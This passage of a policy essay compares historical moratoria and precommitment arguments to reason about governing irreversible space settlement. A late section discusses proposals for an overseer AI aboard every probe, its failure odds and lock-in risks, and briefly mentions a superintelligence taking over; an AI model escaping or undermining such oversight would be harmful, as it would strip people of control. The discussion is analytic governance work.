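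Private groups have ignored the decision at least twice. In 2012 a company put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the sea off western Canada to make plankton grow. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, hoping to reflect a little sunlight. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban, citing the 2010 decision. A non-binding decision can therefore still help a government that wants to act. By late 2026 nobody had tried geoengineering on a scale that could noticeably cool the planet.

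### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and mostly use right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets by shape, so they might not recognise it.

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against making a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger. As with recombinant DNA, some of the people best placed to do the work were asking for restraint. The group thought scientists were at least a decade away from being able to make one.

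It is uncertain how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be, but if it spread, nobody could recall it. It would find less food, since most nutrients would have the wrong shape for it. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* cites British government advisers who noted that the bacterium's structure might help it evade immunity but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

Scientists at a 2025 conference at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a UNESCO committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium, while the British research funder UKRI only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards government action.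 A workshop at the US National Academies considered how to govern the technical milestones leading to a mirror bacterium.

The Asilomar exit condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins without making anything that reproduces. However, such tests may not show how a whole organism would behave in soil or a lung.

The UN's scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, found in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the parts needed for mirror organisms, including enzymes. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) still described the organisms as hypothetical and reported progress on detecting them. No binding international ban exists.

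### Eight cases side by side

| Case | Stated reason | Exit condition | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Altered bacteria might spread disease | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | None (voluntary) | Full compliance; ended after seven months |
| Modified crops in the EU, 1998 | Risks to health and wildlife | Labelling and tracing rules | Five governments could block approvals | Ended in 2004; disagreement continued |
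| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | An accident might start a pandemic | A new government policy | Control of federal funding | Ended in 2017; dispute reopened |
| Antarctic minerals, 1991 | Protecting the environment and science | No end date; unanimity, or a review conference from 2048 | Treaty, inspections and arbitration | In force; allegations of prospecting |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Uncertain data and moral disagreement | Assessment by 1990, then a three-quarters vote | Treaty, but members could object or leave | In force; Norway and Japan hunt outside it |
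| Heritable genome editing, 2015 onwards | Safety and ethics | Proof of safety and public agreement; ten years in the 2025 call | National laws | Three known births; bans in many countries |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | Risks to biodiversity | Adequate science and consideration of risks | None (guidance) | Small private releases; no large-scale use |
| Mirror life, 2024 onwards | Infections that immune systems might miss | Research showing no severe risk | Almost none | Nobody can make it yet |

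The bans that lasted did not need perfect obedience, because the breaches did limited damage. Whale populations can grow back if the hunting is light enough. He Jiankui's experiment changed the lives of three children and their families, but it did not spread through the population. A ban on self-replicating probes might not survive even one breach. Mirror life is the closest comparison, since it could also multiply out of anyone's control, but restraint there is untested because scientists cannot yet create it.

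### What might explain survival

Low commercial value could explain why several of these moratoria lasted. A 1992 American study that Coleman cites estimated that Antarctic oil fields large enough to be worth developing probably held about 6 billion barrels in total, or about two months of the world's current oil use, so mining companies gave up very little. Few people eat whale meat, and mirror bacteria have no obvious customer because drug companies can use mirror molecules without them. Recombinant DNA and modified crops, by contrast, were worth a great deal, and the pauses on them ended.

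But gain-of-function research had no large market either, and that pause ended after three years. Heritable editing could attract rich customers, yet no clinic openly sells it. The value of breaking a ban can also change. If most of the 70 billion tonnes Russia reported turned out to be recoverable oil, the Antarctic ban would come under pressure it has never faced.

A moratorium probably lasts longer if only a few actors can do the forbidden thing, because they are easier to watch and persuade. Few can drill in Antarctica, since it takes icebreakers and a lot of money. But gain-of-function research also involved only a few laboratories, and its pause did not last. Many fertility clinics could attempt heritable editing, yet after more than ten years only one scientist is known to have taken it as far as a birth, though others may have kept quiet.

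A clear exit condition does not seem to make a ban last. The EU's halt on crops had a clear condition, and meeting it helped to end the halt. The whaling commission had a clear date for its assessment, but the ban continued after that date because members still needed a three-quarters vote to raise the limit.

This suggests another explanation, that bans last when many separate parties must agree to end them. One country can keep the Antarctic ban in place until 2048, and a minority can keep the whaling ban. By contrast, the European Commission ended the halt on crops by itself, American officials lifted the gain-of-function pause in a day, and a single meeting was enough to end the moratorium at Asilomar. If so, the hundred parties' voting rule for lifting a ban on launches matters at least as much as the date of their planned vote.

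Eight cases are too few to show whether this explanation, or any of the others, is right. Whoever proposed it already knew how the cases had turned out, and people who look for a pattern in so few cases will usually find one. If a researcher tried ten irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them sorted the lifted bans from the lasting ones with at most one mistake.

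The cases also differ too much to count equally. The whaling vote was 44 years ago, but the warning about mirror life came less than two years ago and may not have had time to fail. Three of the lasting cases are partly or wholly appeals rather than binding bans. The cases are not independent either, because scientists who worry about mirror life have deliberately copied Asilomar.

Famous moratoria are also an unrepresentative sample, because people tend to forget the ones that collapsed. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Several major military powers did not sign when the ban came up for renewal in 1907. They included Germany and France, which were both bombing cities from the air within ten years.

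## When an irreversible commitment is desirable

People sometimes want an act to be permanent, even though a moratorium is meant to guard against permanence. Campaigners against slavery, for example, wanted freedom to be permanent. If the hundred parties ruled out all irreversible acts before their vote, they might also rule out some of the measures that would keep the vote free.

### Commitments that protect later choice

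The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 ended slavery in the United States, except as a punishment for crime. It took away an option that slaveholders wanted to keep, and it gave about four million people choices they had never had. It worked better because it was hard to repeal, since someone who expected to be free for only ten years would have been foolish to buy land or testify against a former owner.

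An irreversible commitment can just as easily protect an evil. In March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery within a state, but too few states ratified it. Both this amendment and the Thirteenth, which abolished slavery, were attempts to bind later generations. They differ in whether they let more or fewer people run their own lives.

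The usual model for binding oneself is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens sing but knew that the song would lure him to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. The political theorist Jon Elster made the story famous among social scientists and returned to it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). One chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, lists what people protect themselves against by binding themselves: passion, changes in what they want, and failing to carry out their plans when the time comes. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists.

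It is harder to say whether a whole society can bind itself. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government by consent can fit with a constitution that limits what later people may consent to. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarises Holmes's answer. A crowd can't decide anything until it has a procedure for deciding, and it can't get far if the losers may reopen the choice of procedure after every vote. People who make the procedure hard to change therefore help later generations to act. If any of the hundred parties could replace majority rule whenever it lost, the vote in year fifty would settle nothing.

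The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that Ulysses is a poor model for a constitution that binds later majorities. Ulysses was sane when he gave the order and expected to be mad later, whereas the drafters of a constitution and a later majority are both sane and simply disagree. Ulysses also gave his crew exact instructions, but judges have to interpret vague principles. Waldron added that if the worry is a passing panic, a compulsory delay would deal with it. Kis replies that even calm, well-meaning people have a reason to bind themselves to one procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce good decisions.

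This is a good defence of entrenching a procedure, such as a rule that everyone may speak, which can improve any later decision about the stars. It is a much weaker defence of entrenching a result, such as a rule that people must settle them, because that only prevents some of those decisions.

Elster came to doubt that constitutions are mainly self-binding. His friend Jens Arup Seip, a historian, had told him that politicians only want to bind other people, not themselves. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears. Rothwell (2025), in a doctoral dissertation, argues that both sides of the debate wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. Even if she is right, the people who end up bound need some reason to accept the commitment. Party 7 could fairly point out that in year three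 a ban on launches takes nothing from the other ninety-nine parties, since none of them can launch.

### Removing a danger for good

Eradicating smallpox was better than controlling it because control has to succeed every year. A disease with a 2 per cent chance of escaping control each year has a 64 per cent chance of escaping at least once in fifty years. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries could stop vaccinating children against it.

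Someone determined to bring smallpox back might be able to. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered from a company. Eradication ended the unintended spread of the disease, which hardly anyone wants back. It would therefore pass the earlier test for foreclosing options, which is whether anybody wants the lost outcome.

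Disarmament works similarly, but its permanence also reassures the other side. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Russia could enrich uranium again, but this would take large plants and a lot of time. Stored warheads might be ready within weeks, so a rival would have to plan as if they were still in service.

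An agreement to disarm is dangerous if only one side destroys its weapons. Parties that distrust each other can disarm in matched steps, each scrapping a tenth of its weapons and inspecting the other's work before continuing. A side that cheated would then gain a small lead rather than a decisive one.

### Promises that nobody can take back

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a person can gain by giving up a choice. He imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise not to, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling's solution was for the victim to hand over evidence of a crime the victim has committed, so that the kidnapper could ruin him if he talked. Schelling also argued that companies benefit from the right to be sued,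 because nobody would lend to a borrower they couldn't take to court.

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic precommitment, which is meant to change what someone else does, from non-strategic precommitment. Schelling's victim binds himself strategically. Ulysses' precommitment is non-strategic because the sirens sing whether or not he is bound.

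One party can end a race by binding itself if the race is driven by fear, but not if it is driven by greed, as the race between Party 7 and Party 12 shows. In the original payoff table, each did better by launching, whatever the other did. If Party 7 irrevocably gave up its launcher, Party 12 would launch and take the whole prize, so both would have to give up their launchers together. But in the version where launching alone would badly damage a party's reputation, Party 12 would launch only out of fear that Party 7 was about to. Once Party 7 has given up its launcher, Party 12 has nothing to fear and does better by waiting.

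The same technique makes threats credible. Party 7 could build a probe that launches automatically if the others vote for a ban, and announce that it can't switch the probe off. This would be wrong because the others would believe the threat.

### Opportunities that close

Permanence was useful in the cases so far, but in a rescue it is only a drawback. In the 1960s, water rising behind a new dam at Aswan was going to cover two ancient temples at Abu Simbel in Egypt. Engineers sawed the temples into blocks and rebuilt them on higher ground. The cuts can't be undone, and the engineers would surely have preferred a reversible method. But they had to act before the water rose, and cutting the temples apart was better than letting them be submerged.

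People sometimes defend early space settlement as a rescue of this kind. If humanity might destroy itself before it finishes deliberating, a second home could save humanity and the deliberation. Schwartz doubts that settlements could do this any time soon. That doubt is reasonable, because a base that relied on Earth for medicine and computer chips would fail soon after those supplies stopped.

Schwartz also warns that settlers and their descendants could be exploited, and he would not permit a settlement that reduced people's freedom to decide whether to have children. This second limit is especially hard to meet if the settlement is meant as insurance, because it can't replace humanity unless its members have enough children. The worse things looked on Earth, the more its leaders would pressure members to have them.

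A probe that could raise people from stored cells on arrival would avoid the problem of supplies, though nobody knows how to build one. Launching it would be the most irreversible kind of launch, but it would also bring a serious benefit. If the risk of extinction is one in a thousand each year and Party 7 launches such a probe in year three, it will protect against a roughly 4.6 per cent chance that humanity dies out before the vote.

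But the parties could get most of the same benefit from a ship that waits in the outer solar system under their joint control and activates only if signals from Earth stop. A radio order could reach it within hours, so they could bring it back if they voted to stay at home. The ship would survive a war or a plague on Earth, though it might not escape a hostile superintelligence, which could go looking for it. Insurance is therefore an argument for a refuge, but it is an argument for settling another star only if no closer refuge would work.

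### Experiments on keeping options open

Psychologists have found that people often overvalue the chance to change their minds. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught photography to 64 Harvard students, who each made two prints and had to give one away. Some could swap the prints during the next few days. The others had to make a final choice, and the experimenter told them she was sending the rejected print to England that night. Some students predicted how much they would like the print they kept, while others only reported, a few days later, how much they liked it.

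Students who could not swap prints came to like the one they kept more, relative to the one they gave up, than students who could swap. The students who made predictions had expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Only one student asked to swap. Gilbert and Ebert excluded that student and several others, so the result is based on 25 people.

Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so in a second study students learned whether it was final only after choosing. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between the ones they had ranked third and fourth. Half of them waited fifteen minutes and then ranked the posters again. Of these, those who had to keep their poster moved it up by 0.71 of a place on average, while those with a month to exchange it moved it down by 0.07. When the researchers described both versions to 89 other students,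 66 per cent said they would rather be in the one that allowed exchanges.

*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) reports that people are consistently less satisfied with reversible decisions and regret them more. *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggests that this is because a final choice draws people's attention to the good points of what they chose.

People will also give up earnings to keep an option they don't need. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had 157 people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside any room paid about three cents on average, and moving to another room used up a click. For some players all the doors stayed open, while for others a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and vanished for good after fifteen clicks without a visit.

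Players with vanishing doors changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 for other players. They gave up 14 per cent of what they could have earned by staying in one room, while the others gave up 8 per cent. In later experiments, the difference remained when players knew that all the rooms had the same average payment, and when each move also cost them three cents.

In the most revealing version, players could bring back a vanished door for free. They no longer had a practical reason to stop a door from vanishing, but they still changed rooms 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely concluded that people acted more to avoid the feeling of loss than to keep their flexibility.

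Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, defend the players. They replicated the effect with 63 students and slot machines in imaginary casinos. When students heard a rumour that a casino's machines paid less the longer someone used them, they changed rooms much more often, especially if unused rooms could close. When they heard that machines paid more with use, they moved less. The students responded sensibly to these false rumours, because a person whose current option may run out needs alternatives.

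These experiments are weak evidence about whether any of the hundred parties should launch. The students chose for themselves, whereas Party 7 would be choosing for people who had asked it not to. That people like an outcome more when it is final is also poor evidence that it was the right one. If people make the best of whatever they can't change, they would probably learn to live with a bad settlement of the galaxy as well as a good one, and their children would have nothing to compare it with. The experimenters had made the doors worthless, while the parties are deliberating because they don't know what their options are worth. Gilbert and Ebert themselves think the chance to change one's mind is valuable when people know little about the choice and could make a terrible mistake.

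The door game suggests asking whether someone would still object to closing an option if anybody could reopen it for free. If so, they are probably reacting to the loss itself, and the parties needn't spend much to please them.

### Safeguards that have to outlast the deliberation

A society that wants to keep its options open may have to make some arrangements permanent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. If lock-in is unavoidable, he would push for open-minded and morally exploratory values.

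A rule against conquest works best if it has no foreseeable end, because an expiry date would make the peace less safe long before it arrived. Suppose the parties' rule against attacking one another expired in year fifty. Any party that expected to win a war would spend year forty-nine preparing for it, and a rival that foresaw this might attack in year forty-eight.

Robin Hanson accepts that values might lock in but thinks MacAskill overlooks a danger in his own remedy. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that a central power strong enough to secure a long reflection, or to stop some nations from outgrowing others, could itself lock values in. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. A guardian AI aboard every probe would raise the same worry.

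A safeguard can also be too weak. Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* describes the objection that a constitutional precaution may be futile because the people it is meant to restrain have every reason to ignore it and nobody else has a reason to enforce it. If Party 7 grew strong enough to conquer the others, a permanent rule against conquest would not restrain it.

The parties can reduce both dangers by making the rule permanent but the power to enforce it temporary. The United States Constitution does something similar by letting Congress raise an army but forbidding it to fund one for more than two years at a time. Changing that limit would take a constitutional amendment, while the army's money runs out unless Congress votes for more. This won't stop an army willing to seize the treasury, but it means the enforcers repeatedly need the consent of others, who can refuse by doing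 nothing.

MacAskill's preferred values are not neutral either. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticizes him for paying too little attention to conscience. A believer who thinks God has already settled the main moral questions may see "morally exploratory" as a euphemism for someone else's creed. More people can accept a permanent commitment if it covers less. Even this believer could accept permanent rights to leave, speak and vote, because she might need them herself.

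### Three conditions

These cases suggest a test for irreversible acts before the deliberation ends. The parties might allow one only if:

1. it leaves the people taking part, and those who will succeed them, with more choice overall than they would otherwise have;
2. waiting would lose the chance, and nothing easier to reverse would achieve the same purpose;
3. parties with opposed values could accept it without first changing those values.

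| Commitment | More choice overall? | Would waiting lose the chance? | Acceptable to opposed parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing slavery | Yes, for people who had almost none | Yes, for those who would die enslaved | Not to slaveholders |
| Permanent rule against conquest | Yes | Yes, once one party could win | To all but a likely conqueror |
| Destroying stored weapons | Yes, if everyone does it | Possibly, if a crisis is near | Yes, in matched steps |
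| Settling another star as insurance | Only if it prevents extinction | No, if a refuge would do | Not to those who want the star left alone |

Acceptance can't require unanimity. If slaveholders had been able to veto abolition, they could have preserved the worst restriction on choice in the country. The parties should therefore ignore an objection if it defends only power over other people's lives. They will disagree about which objections those are, but anyone can recognise an enslaved person's claim to her own life without a theory of how the galaxy should be used.

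For disputes about space, the parties could require support from both sides. If sixty favoured settlement and forty opposed it, an early irreversible act might need at least thirty-one votes from the first group and twenty-one from the second. Northern Ireland's Assembly uses a similar rule for some decisions, requiring a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. Such a rule gives people a reason to join the other side in name only, so the parties would have to record who was on each side before anyone proposed a launch.

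### A zealot applies the test

Suppose the leader of Party 7 believes he has a sacred duty to fill the galaxy with life. In year three he announces that his launch meets all three conditions. He argues that trillions of people will be born and make their own choices, that waiting could lose the chance because the vote might go against him, and that everybody could accept the launch because everybody values life.

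In his first claim, the leader counts people who will exist only if he launches. Even someone who meant to fill the galaxy with his own worshippers could widen choice in this way by creating enough people. The condition therefore refers to those taking part in the deliberation and their successors. The leader may reply that this leaves out the people he cares about most, but it does so only until the vote, and he has fifty years to argue on their behalf.

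He also mistakes losing the power to impose a populated galaxy on the others for losing the chance to have one. If the parties decide in year fifty that they want one, they can still have it, although a tiny fraction of the more distant galaxies will be out of reach by then.

He has guessed whether the other parties would accept, although he could have asked them all by radio. The conditions are nearly useless if each party may certify that its own act meets them, because the party most optimistic about its own plans will always pass.

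A more sympathetic zealot might sincerely expect a war to kill everyone by year ten. The others can't prove him wrong, but they can offer to build the refuge ship with him. If he refuses the offer because the ship wouldn't spread life among the stars, he wasn't launching to make sure humanity survives a war. If he accepts and the others refuse to pay for the ship, his case for launching becomes much stronger, and the test may stop the one party that has judged the danger correctly.

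## Rules between permission and prohibition

The refuge ship would give the leader of Party 7 some of what he wants without deciding the vote for everyone else. Other compromises could do the same, such as letting him launch once the others agree, only for research, or only with a safeguard on board. But each of these rules also closes off some options, and each can fail.

### Asking before leaving

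In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests adding a short clause to any new space law or treaty. The clause would allow travel beyond the solar system, and claims to own what is there, only with international agreement. He thinks an advocate might get this adopted without much resistance.

American policy may leave room for such a clause. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) reports that the president asserted Americans' right to develop and settle the solar system under American law, but issued no new instructions to federal agencies. The passage Salter (2026) quotes in *How do we settle the final frontier?* also concerns the solar system, not other stars.

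The clause will probably be harder to pass later. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. A government with nearly all the rockets would give up a lot by letting other countries approve its launches, and nobody else could easily make it comply. In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours writes that early work could make an irreversible mistake in space less likely, but that the path to making a big difference is less clear than in its top recommended areas.

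A requirement for "international agreement" also needs a voting rule. If each of the hundred parties has a veto, one determined opponent can block settlement forever. If a bare majority is enough, fifty-one parties can impose an irreversible decision on the other forty-nine.

MacAskill also suggests allowing travel beyond the solar system only if others can verify that it is for science. But purposes are hard to verify, as the dispute over Russian surveys in Antarctica shows, and a probe sent to photograph a planet might also carry a 30-gram replicator. Inspectors would do better to check what a craft can do. Forethought notes that probes pose no threat if they travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating technology. A camera that flies past a star and cannot copy itself leaves almost all later choices open. A rule based on capability would still fail if inspectors missed a small replicator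 or approved a general-purpose robot that later received new instructions by radio.

### Rules that start later

The parties could also agree now on a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. MacAskill's examples are the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, and the growth of the space economy to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. People may accept such a rule more easily because it restricts nobody today. It also doesn't require anyone to forecast when the event will occur. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for preparing governments for many possible AI futures instead of relying on uncertain predictions.

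The 1 per cent trigger depends heavily on what counts as the space economy. The World Economic Forum put it at $630 billion in 2023, about 0.6 per cent of world output, but that figure included satellite television and phone apps that use satellite navigation. On that measure, the rule might start within a few years, before anyone had mined anything. If only sales of material from space counted, the total would be close to zero, and it might stay there even while one party took Mercury apart, because machines that build more machines for their owner don't sell anything. A physical trigger, such as the amount of power that machines collect away from Earth, would be harder to miss.

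The rule must also start early enough. MacAskill considers an economy that doubles every six months. At that rate, a space economy would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's present output to 100 per cent in about three years and four months, which might be too little time for the parties to hire and train inspectors. A single interstellar launch might use far less than 1 per cent of world output, so a trigger based on output suits industry in the solar system better than it suits probes.

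### Limits on quantity

In 2019 the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that people use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential, and leave the rest as wilderness. They estimated that one-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

They chose an eighth because exponential growth gives little warning. Once industry has used an eighth of a resource, three more doublings will exhaust it. They calculated that at 3.5 per cent growth a year, industry would reach the limit in about 400 years and use up the rest 60 years later. Sixty years might be enough time to change course, but if self-copying machines doubled every year, the parties would have only three years.

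The one-eighth rule lets people permanently use up the first eighth, so it doesn't satisfy those who want a particular asteroid or planet left alone. It could also start a race to take as much of that eighth as possible, unless the parties agree beforehand on how to divide it. The limit works for probes only if they stop copying themselves when they reach it.

### Releasing resources in stages

The AI Futures Project's Space Governance Plan, a supplement to *AI 2040* filed under "Speculative Analysis", suggests one possibility of distributing 10 per cent of space resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on, so that later people could correct mistakes in earlier distributions. It also considers a waiting period before people may sell their claims, so that they don't permanently give up something before they know what it is worth.

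If each release date were ten times as far away as the last, the final tenth would be released after ten billion years. By then, most of the galaxies that are reachable now would be out of reach because of the expansion of space, so nobody could collect all of that share. Spacing the releases more closely would avoid this. The first release is a bigger problem for the hundred parties, because handing out even a tenth in year three would decide what happens to those stars before the vote.

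Forethought's proposal would give each person an equal share of everything in reach. One reader suggested instead increasing each person's resources tenfold, seeing what happened, and then doing it again. It would take about nine steps to reach each person's share of a swarm of collectors around the Sun, all before anyone left the solar system. With five years to evaluate each step, this would take forty-five years, which just fits within the fifty-year deliberation. Because each step would multiply resources by ten, a mistake noticed before the next step would affect a tenth as much as it would afterward. But some dangers might not appear until colonies were too far apart to help or restrain each other, and tests near the Sun would not reveal them.

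Releasing stars in stages also requires someone to enforce the schedule. Settlers who have used up the stars released to them may not wait for the next release, and Earth may be too far away to stop them.

### A guardian on every probe

To solve this problem, Forethought proposes sending the enforcer along with the probes. The AI Futures Project had earlier mentioned in passing that an AI on each probe could protect property rights, and *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* notes that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea in 2022. In Forethought's version of August 2026, people would first settle the enforcer's design and its short code. They might wait until technology has almost stopped improving, when they would know better what the enforcer must guard against. It would have to be ready by the time the first dangerous probe left, because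 one sent later might never catch up or might be too weak when it arrived. In the new colony, the enforcer would stay in control by watching factories and new AI systems. It would make every further probe carry a copy of itself and stop any probe that broke agreed rules against wasteful racing.

The overseer could also enforce contracts. Someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy might each promise to use some resources as the other wished, but if one cheated, the other would not find out for about two million years. With an overseer in each place, both could trust the deal. Forethought is less sure whether overseers should collect taxes.

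Forethought admits that the scheme involves some lock-in. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while rogues will evade or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought still thinks the scheme may be close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe, compared with alternatives such as an AI that makes every important decision in each star system. It supports the scheme only on the condition that the overseers are guaranteed to enforce only the narrow code. Nobody can guarantee this yet, but Forethought expects engineers to manage it eventually by building provably secure AI systems with precisely specified powers.

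Under the scheme, no colony could govern itself entirely, and colonies would lose much of the privacy they might want, since the overseers may have to monitor every large industrial site. The overseers could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to others, but nobody would be left to prevent suffering inside it.

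Forethought wants the expected number of overseer failures, across all colonies and all time, to be far below one. If probes settled 100 billion stars and the parties accepted 0.01 expected failures, the overseer at each star could have at most a one in ten trillion chance of ever failing.

If every colony's overseer has the same design, one flaw could affect them all, but using several designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every colony is unprotected. With ten designs, the chance that all are flawed is almost zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6 per cent. One design is therefore safer if a single rogue colony could destroy the universe, while several are better if a rogue colony could harm only itself and its neighbours.

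The power to change the code is another weak point. Whoever controlled updates would control every overseer, so the parties might require several separate bodies to approve each change. They would also have to decide who votes on changes, a question Forethought leaves open.

### Conditions for altered people and new minds

The parties could require changes to the mind to be reversible. A clinic could offer to alter someone's values only if it could restore them and the person agreed in advance to have their old values restored for a month after the first year. The person would decide during that month whether to continue with the change. This would prevent the change from removing every wish to undo it, but the clinic might have to restore someone who now refused, and people who think nobody may override a refusal would find that unacceptable. The rule would also prevent people from making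 permanent vows of this kind before the vote. It could fail less visibly if the restored person had a spouse or employer who had also been altered and who pressed them to return to the altered values.

Keeping an original is less useful for new minds, because a saved copy of a mind's first state does not cancel what people owe to the mind that grew from it. A cap on the number of new minds would limit that obligation. The parties could probably look after a thousand artificial minds for fifty years, whatever they later concluded about them. If one mind and its copies doubled every month, they would exceed a thousand in the tenth month, so inspectors would need to count often. The cap would not prevent one superintelligence from taking over, so the parties would also have to limit each mind's capability.

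A group could also limit how many of its members make permanent changes before the vote. If 2 per cent of unaltered members chose a procedure each year, a cap of 5 per cent of the membership would be reached during the third year. People on the waiting list would have a real complaint, but the altered members could not become a majority before the vote.

Review boards can consider each case separately. In 2015 Britain legalised mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's DNA to replace faulty DNA in mitochondria, the structures that power cells. Daughters born this way can pass the change on to their children. The country's fertility regulator must approve each patient. By July 2025 it had approved 35, and eight babies had been born. Case-by-case approval stops reckless clinics and produces evidence slowly enough for people to act on it.

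A board that considers one patient at a time may miss the combined effect of thousands of reasonable approvals, so it also needs a cap on approvals. If each of the hundred parties has its own board, applicants can go to the most lenient one, which would then decide for everybody, much as the most optimistic party decides whether a launch happens.

### Laws that expire

All these rules need an expiry date, or at least a date when people must reconsider them. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions include reauthorisation clauses, so that they lapse after, say, twenty years unless renewed. He considers this especially suitable for rules about space and the rights of AI systems, because people do not yet know what the right decisions are.

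Thomas Jefferson made the same argument to James Madison in 1789. Using mortality tables, he calculated that most adults alive when a law passed would be dead after about 19 years, and concluded that enforcing it any longer was "an act of force and not of right". He thought the power to repeal was not enough, because obstacles could prevent a majority from using it. Madison replied that expiry dates would encourage factions, lower the value of property as the date approached, and risk leaving a country without a government.

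Madison's last worry is serious for a ban on launches, because Party 7 could launch during a gap of just one day. Jefferson's calculation depends on how long people live. If medicine extended life expectancy to 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, half the adults would take about 970 years to die, and the law could last that long. The parties would do better to base the interval on how quickly they expect to learn.

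MacAskill mentions that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. This would suit digital minds, since a mind running a thousand times faster than ours would experience twenty years in about a week. But humans could not keep up with weekly renewals, and a party that disliked a law could make it expire sooner by running more computers.

His example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill says that starting with temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Those countries had good reason to want a later negotiation, because the American member began with about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreements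 limited each member to 40 per cent. The interim agreements stayed in force until the new ones replaced them. This avoided Madison's gap, but it gave anyone who liked the old terms a reason to negotiate slowly.

An expiry date on a permission gives its holder a reason to hurry. The American communications regulator has given SpaceX a 15-year licence for up to a million data-centre satellites, according to *The Orbital Enclosure*, a Common Dreams opinion piece against the decision. The company must launch the first by November 2033 and the rest by 2040. Such deadlines stop a company from holding a licence it doesn't use, but the parties should not attach one to permission for an irreversible act.

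### Who can end a ban

The rule for ending a ban determines which side can get its way by doing nothing. The table shows what would happen if sixty of the hundred parties favoured launching and if only forty-five did.

| How the ban ends | 60 favour launching | 45 favour launching | Who holds the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date, with no extension | It ends | It ends | Nobody can prolong it |
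| By a two-thirds vote to lift it | It continues | It continues | Any 34 parties can keep it |
| Unless a simple majority renews it | It ends | It continues | Any 50 parties can end it |
| When experts reach a finding | Depends on the experts | Depends on the experts | The panel, and whoever appoints it |

A fixed end date is simple and addresses the fear of a pause that never ends, but it lets Party 7 launch in year fifty even if most parties have concluded that it shouldn't. Under the parties' framework, fifty-one of them could also vote to move the date, so it would work much like a majority vote to renew the pause.

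Requiring a two-thirds vote to lift the ban makes the irreversible choice the harder one to reach, but it also lets thirty-four parties that prefer an empty sky keep the ban in place indefinitely.

A majority vote to renew takes that power away from them, but the ban then lapses if any vote fails. Even if launching would be a mistake, a ban that faced ten renewal votes, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, would have a 40 per cent chance of lapsing. The parties could reduce this to about 2.5 per cent by ending the ban only after two failed votes a year apart. In practice, voters might make the same mistake twice, but the year would at least give people time to notice what they were about to allow.

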